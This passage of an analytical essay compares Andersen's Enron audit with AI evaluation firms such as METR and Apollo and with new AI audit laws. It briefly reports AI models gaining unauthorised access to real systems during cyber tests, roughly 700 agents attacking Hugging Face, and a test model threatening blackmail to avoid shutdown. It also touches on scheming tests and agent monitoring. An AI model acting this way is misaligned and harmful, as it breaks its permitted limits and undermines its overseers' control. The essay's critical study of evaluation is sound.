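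A fall from 20% to 8% in one year is large enough to raise doubts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvement "remarkable". Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that problems abroad have become more common in audits of listed companies since 2022. The Big Four may really have improved, since their rate was already falling before the board changed, but more lenient inspections would produce the same figures.

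Small differences in deficiency rates between firms mean little. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed and in six of 64 at PricewaterhouseCoopers. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, the large firms' trade body, also warns that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so a firm's rate may not hold for its other work.

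Even a perfectly reliable deficiency rate would not show whether engagement partners overrule their specialists. Suppose that in ten of 64 inspected audits the partner overruled a specialist on a question where the rules allow some judgment. If the files contain enough evidence and the inspectors accept the accounting, the firm's rate is zero. Another firm might always follow its specialists' advice and have a rate of 10% because its junior staff tested too few invoices.

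AS 1215 requires each audit file to record disagreements with the people consulted, so PCAOB inspectors could count them and publish how often the specialist's view prevailed, but they don't. A habit of overruling specialists would fall under criticism of the firm's overall quality control, which the Act keeps confidential if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

Logothetis now wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This could help if inspectors ask how a firm settles disagreements between its partners and its specialists. But they would also read fewer of the files in which those disagreements have to be written down.

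## 2023 to 2026: who pays AI evaluation firms and who can overrule their findings

AI evaluation firms, the outside organisations that test developers' models or check their safety claims, have no equivalent of the PCAOB. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that when developers give these firms non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the firm works, what it examines and what it publishes. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation firms and would gain from more auditing, but the contract terms disclosed since then mostly support their description.

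### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. But the companies give it a large supply of free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for when people use their models.

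METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to money from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune" to conflicting incentives. METR now refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and sold her shares in it to limit her conflict of interest. When she left, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company, though she later understood from legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable.

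Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is closer to an audit firm because it expects to be paid. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm asks for market-rate fees that never depend on the result, rules out side grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and has staff with a conflict step aside. These rules are sensible, but Andersen's audit fee did not formally depend on the result either. Andersen was under pressure because it could lose next year's fee, and a ban on contingent payment does not remove that risk.

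The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so a developer cannot threaten its income. But it can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. The institute also helps fund METR, so two of the best-known evaluators are not financially independent of each other.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, publishes a list of its larger donors, which makes it easier to see whom it depends on. The list, *Funders*, includes $22.7 million for general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

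### What Epoch could not tell its mathematicians

In November 2024, Epoch launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December, when OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark for its new o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards.

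Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

None of this shows that OpenAI changed a result or trained on the problems. But readers judging o3's score did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see much of it. The mathematicians might also have refused to contribute or asked for different terms if they had known. Enron's audit committee, by contrast, knew about Andersen's fees, though it did little about them.

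### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

In August 2025 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text first. METR disclosed this requirement in the report and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

A developer can reasonably check that a report does not reveal trade secrets, but for that it needs only the power to remove them, not to approve the whole text, including the conclusions. Enron had no right to approve Andersen's audit opinion. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used its approval right to change a finding, but authors who know that the company's lawyers must approve a report may word it more cautiously.

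METR has since obtained better terms. Participating companies had no right to approve the publication of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier deals. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR did not point out every redaction.

Companies in METR's pilot could also leave without anyone being told, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If six companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the report would have covered five, and readers would have had no way to know about the sixth. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

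### Cyber tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking skills, ran tests with developers in which models reached real companies' systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber testing and described its new controls on 31 August.

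OpenAI made a similar disclosure on 4 August, after two outside testing partners identified incidents. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls combined with the growing abilities of its models, so it did not hold the testers solely responsible.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examine its internal records. On 26 August the researchers reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

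The investigators had little time to examine so many records. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

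The main constraint on METR's work was access. Even so, the investigation compares well with Andersen's inquiries at Enron. Within about six weeks of the attack, the investigators published an account that was embarrassing for OpenAI, whereas Andersen's doubts about the Raptors became public only after Enron had collapsed.

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to review its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more openness about redactions in future.

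### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies were proposing to give evaluators what Andersen's auditors had at Enron, a permanent place in the client's offices.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work with other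 companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, if there is a strong enough reason.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can only require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information (also reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). This is a large improvement on the GPT-5 report, because readers can at least learn that METR objects to a redaction.

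Other evaluators working with Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle group gets more information and may publish without permission. For now only METR has full access, so the strong terms apply only to its work with Anthropic.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The most obvious difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to host METR and can presumably end the arrangement, although doing so soon after a public promise would be embarrassing.

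METR has continued to publish since it moved in. METR released reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the programme to the voluntary White House Accord that the large developers had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi compiled the terms for each assessor in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

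| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | Four months, with OpenAI selecting which staff it may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
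| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has fairly good publication rights. It will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken the evidence readers see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

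Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and office gossip, but it also lets management keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it.

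Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An assessor has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it, even if no sale takes place.

Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees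 whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is arguably an auditor's job.

OpenAI has at least written down some protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which has sections on dispute resolution, statements by employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. But the engagements are so short that OpenAI doesn't need to dismiss an assessor it dislikes. It can let the agreement expire and choose somebody else.

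### OpenAI fires METR's main contact

In early October, between Altman's promise and OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

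Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also claimed another breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, but did not explain it.

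The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company may legitimately fire people for leaking its designs, and disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out. But if Korbak's account is accurate, he lost his job over the contact that OpenAI had assigned him to maintain.

Carl Bass worked for the auditor, while Korbak worked for OpenAI, the company under review. No one has reported that OpenAI asked METR to remove one of METR's researchers. Still, METR lost the person inside OpenAI who knew its investigation best, and other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

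### No known case of an overruled evaluator

No public evidence shows that managers at METR, Apollo, Epoch, Irregular or the UK AI Security Institute overruled their own researchers to please a developer, or that a developer forced any of these organizations to reverse a conclusion. The known episodes concern who could approve a report, who paid for a benchmark, and how much the evaluators could see or publish.

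METR has also stood firm against Anthropic. In October 2025 it agreed with the company's assessment of the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, after a review that used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff (METR, 2025). But in May 2026 it disagreed with Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating AI research.

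METR revised the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was of little use as evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

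METR (2026) published the original and the updated reviews, each with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can compare the two versions. Andersen's Houston team also changed its memos on the Raptors, but in private files and after the trouble had started.

One adverse review does not show that evaluators always prevail. As with auditors, outsiders would probably not hear of a dispute that ended quietly. The companies that could leave METR's 2026 pilot without notice, or approve a report before publication, could have hidden such a dispute.

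### Access in place of fees

Enron could pressure Andersen by threatening to withdraw its fees. A developer cannot do that to METR, but it can withhold the models and records that METR studies. METR lists five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each accounted for an equal share of this work, losing one would remove a fifth of it, a far larger share than Enron contributed to Andersen's revenue.

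METR could still pay its staff if a developer cut it off, whereas David Duncan would have lost most of his work if Enron had left. That makes it easier for METR to refuse bad terms. But researchers at evaluation firms build their skills and reputations through access to the newest models, and the six people inside Anthropic now work on only that company. In some ways they depend on Anthropic as much as Duncan depended on Enron, even though Anthropic does not pay them.

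Donors create a different risk, because several of METR's supporters fund work on catastrophic risks from AI and may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made this kind of accusation in 2025, when he called the methods behind some tests of scheming "designed to grab headlines". METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 and disagreed with it in 2026, which is modest evidence against a fixed bias in either direction.

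### No GAAP and no required opinion

John Stewart could cite a rule when he objected to Enron's accounting, but AI evaluators have no comparable body of rules. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one widely quoted Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Such a test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how likely that behaviour is in ordinary use.

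Without agreed rules, two competent evaluators can disagree about the same model and neither be wrong. A developer can therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding as a dispute over method, or look for an evaluator whose method suits it. OpenAI has published its own guidance on trustworthy outside evaluations, so one of the companies under review is helping to write the standards. Enron did not write GAAP, although GAAP also left room for judgement, as the argument over pooling the Raptors showed.

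One advantage of the lack of rules is that AI developers have no threshold to design around, whereas Enron designed its entities to meet a well-known three percent test.

A developer can generally release a model without an evaluator's approval, although new legal duties to undergo audits may change that. Duncan could have held up Enron's accounts by withholding his audit opinion, but METR's adverse review did not hold up Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. A developer therefore doesn't need to overrule an evaluator, because it can ignore the finding and accept whatever criticism follows.

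An AI developer can also switch evaluators more easily than a listed company can change auditors. Unlike the listed company, the developer has no general duty to disclose its disagreements with the firm it drops, and it may have agreed to keep them confidential.

### Who may review, and who may talk to them

Richard Causey had to complain to Andersen to get Bass off Enron's work. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often has the right to approve the members of an assessor's team in advance. Approval can serve a legitimate purpose, such as checking that a researcher is not about to join a rival. But unless the contract limits the grounds for refusal, OpenAI could reject a researcher it finds too critical, and the public might not find out.

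Employees who want to warn an assessor face a similar obstacle. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before continuing the conversation. At Enron, Sherron Watkins could take her suspicions to Andersen without the company's permission, although Andersen did little with her warning.

Evaluators are also poorly placed to detect deliberate deception by the company, which Andersen gave as its main excuse over Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them.

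### Second opinions inside an evaluation firm

Andersen's specialists could at least look at the facts and disagree with the partners. Confidentiality rules may make even that hard at an AI evaluation firm. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. At Anthropic, METR's team is also walled off from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

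These barriers help METR win access, because developers fear that their secrets will reach competitors. They also make it harder to get a second opinion within METR. If the six researchers at Anthropic disagreed with one another, they might have to settle the matter without the METR colleague best qualified to judge, because that person could not see the evidence.

Little is public about how METR or Apollo resolves internal disagreements, or whether a dissenting researcher can have an objection recorded in the final report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms to protect evaluators from the companies they examine. Those safeguards do not cover disputes within an evaluation firm, like the one at Andersen over pooling the Raptors.

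## 2025 and 2026: the rules being written for AI auditors

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028. California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The EU's code of practice and the White House Accord depend on companies keeping their promises. Under all these rules, developers choose their own auditors.

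### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer therefore picks and pays the auditor, much as a listed company does.

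The duty still gives the auditor a stronger position than METR has. A developer can simply stop working with METR, but a developer covered by the Illinois act that dismisses its auditor must find another before the next audit is due, and few firms can do the work. Large developers must also publish how far third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so readers could notice if the evaluators are no longer involved.

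The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects developers' employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors should benefit too, because they learn a good deal from people inside the company.

The standard the auditor applies is a weaker point. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act as requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain biology test before every release, an auditor can check that the test took place, but the developer may have complied even if the test was a poor one.

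### California: rules for the auditors themselves

Under AB 1405, California will open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The voluntary evaluations METR and Apollo now do would probably fall outside this definition.

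Under California's rule, a registered auditor may not audit its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed for the client. Such a rule probably would have stopped Andersen from advising on the Raptors and then auditing them, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not have done. A registered auditor may still sell the client unrelated services, unless the relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence.

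The legislature weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with clients. Earlier versions barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can accept an offer the day after it ends. The law keeps the 12-month gap for people moving in the other direction, if they had material responsibility at the client for the matters under audit.

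California's rule on records also has a gap. Auditors must keep whatever is "necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results" for ten years, but the rule doesn't require them to keep a specialist's dissent. Andersen's old document policy didn't either, so a file that met that policy might also meet California's rule. California could have copied the SEC's rule, which requires financial auditors to keep such dissents.

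If Carl Bass had worked for a registered AI auditor, his firm could not have punished him for reporting it to the state, provided he had reasonable cause to believe it was breaking the law. He might have argued that David Duncan was not exercising the "independent, objective, and impartial" judgement the law requires, but a partner who sincerely disagrees with a specialist breaks no rule. The law also protects only reports to the authorities. Bass objected only inside the firm, so it could still have taken him off the account.

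Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which spares them from complying with two sets of rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Andersen's partners also had professional standards to follow, so this arrangement may not add much protection.

SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, that of independent verification organisation. The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its pay may not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the organisation is free from the client's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". Of the new American rules, this requirement comes closest to preventing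 what happened to Bass. The agency could go further in its criteria by treating a client's choice of individual reviewers as a form of control.

### The EU code and the White House Accord

The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for the most serious risks, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from these evaluators.

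The second exception is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators, but it also gives a company some reason not to search very hard for one. To limit this, the code requires the company to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord in September 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside assessment, and a committee of independent directors. Under the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator",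 and the directors' committee will receive reports from both the outside assessor and the internal team.

Direct access to the directors is better than what Andersen's specialists had. But the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The words "or evaluator" also allow engagements as short as Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

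The administration met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. Unless a committee meets early, managers will choose the auditor before the directors who are supposed to oversee it have met. The auditor will also start work before the companies have settled the standards it is meant to check.

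### The new rules against Andersen's failures

The table sets the rules against the six failure points in Andersen's review of Enron.

| Rule | Who hires and pays the auditor (point 5) | Other services for the client | Dissent inside the audit firm (points 1, 2 and 6) | Client's power over individual reviewers (points 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit; pay may not depend on the result | Allowed if they do not affect the auditor's judgement | No rule | No ban on replacing a reviewer, but the client may not control the conclusions |
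| AB 1405 | The company | Auditor may not audit its own work | No duty to record it; staff may report breaches to the state | No rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | Auditor must be independent | No known rule | No known rule |
| EU code | The developer | Evaluator must be independent | No rule | No rule |
| White House Accord | The company | Auditor must be independent | No rule, though directors receive the auditor's reports | No rule |

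The last two columns are nearly empty. If an AI audit firm copied Andersen's structure, with a lead partner free to ignore the specialists and write up their advice himself, it could probably satisfy all of these rules. The rules also let the firm choose who helps decide whether to keep a client.

One useful requirement in AB 1405 is that the auditor must describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. Under such a rule, Thomas Bauer would have had to report that Enron had refused to give him the documents on Chewco's funding. But the auditor has to give the report only to the client, so outsiders may never see what it says about these gaps.

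### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

Brundage and colleagues published their proposals in January 2026, before any of the American rules on AI auditors became law. They want auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and to set their own criteria instead of testing only what the developer has selected. Auditors would compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own policies, the law and industry best practice. This would reduce the problem in Illinois, because a weak framework would count against a developer even if the developer had followed it.

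Their most direct borrowing from the aftermath of Enron is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit whose standards the government approves, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also open auditors' consultation files. The PCAOB does not publish how often lead partners overrule their specialists, so the new body would need an explicit duty to do so.

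Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms meant to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Enron stayed with Andersen and had one reviewer replaced, which a ban on changing firms would not have prevented. Contract terms would also have to cover the choice of people within the firm.

Some of their other ideas address problems that evaluators have already had. Auditors would give full, unredacted reports to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, a narrower right than the one OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5 report. A conclusion would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. Financial auditors need this less, because last year's profits don't change after the audit.

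They recommend their lowest level of assurance as a starting point for advanced AI generally. For the leading companies they recommend the second level, at which auditors rely less on what the company tells them. They also suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, especially in health and defence, to get more companies to accept them.

They accept that the developer would pay in the meantime, but want other payment models "urgently explored".

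### Other ways to pay and appoint auditors

One alternative is a common fund. For example, six developers could each pay in $5 million a year, and a public body could assign auditors to them for fixed terms and pay the auditors a fixed fee from the fund. An auditor that wrote a harsh report would lose nothing, because the developer could not dismiss it or cut its fee. A lead partner would also have less reason to overrule a specialist for the client's sake.

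The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that instead assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The researchers also had some readings checked, and later paid auditors partly for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment combined these changes, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the fund alone.

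A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. And random assignment would send an auditor from one AI company to its rival, which developers would resist because they fear leaks.

Government evaluators take no fees from the companies they evaluate, and a government could give them legal power to demand access. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on federal review of advanced models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The companies may find government testing reasonable, or the order may require little of them. But government evaluators answer to political superiors, who may be no more interested in an awkward finding than a client would be.

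Liability works less directly. If a developer must pay for the harm its models cause, both it and its insurer have a reason to want an honest audit. An insurer that hires the auditor is in one way a better client than the developer, because it loses money when the auditor misses something. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require companies that sell to them to carry explicit cover for those risks. But no insurer could cover the worst disasters that AI safety researchers worry about.

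California considered protecting AI developers from liability instead. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has the successive versions). The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield".

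Supporters of such a shield can argue that it gives developers a strong reason to be audited voluntarily. But certification would be worth the same to a developer however strict the certifier was, so developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

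### Cost, expertise and capture

Overseeing auditors could cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the agency's estimate for an earlier version of the bill, reported in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. A company could pass that on to its clients, but a small nonprofit might not be able to afford it. The legislature could avoid this by paying most of the cost from general taxation.

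Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". She has a point, since the final law tells auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist, and hardly any exist for tests of scheming. But auditors must also file their procedures and the basis for their claims of accuracy, which the state will publish. Outsiders can then compare methods, which seems a better way to get standards than waiting for them.

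Finding people with the right expertise is harder. Few people can test an advanced model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one, so strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further. That is probably the best argument for cutting California's 12-month ban on joining a client. A shortage of auditors also makes each client matter more to an auditor's income. Even if one firm audited all six Accord signatories for equal fees, each would supply about 17% of the firm's income, above the 15% that counts as a warning sign under EU rules for financial auditing.

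A public body set up to oversee the auditors could end up serving the industry it regulates, a problem known as capture. The industry will help write the rules in both California and Washington. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and the Accord leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 813 that would have set up a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. Legislators dropped that version and gave a smaller task to an existing agency.

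Engineers from the companies know things that no regulator does, so excluding them would produce worse standards. The greater danger is probably a later change of leadership, like the one at the PCAOB that led to the removal of QC 1000's outside reviewer.
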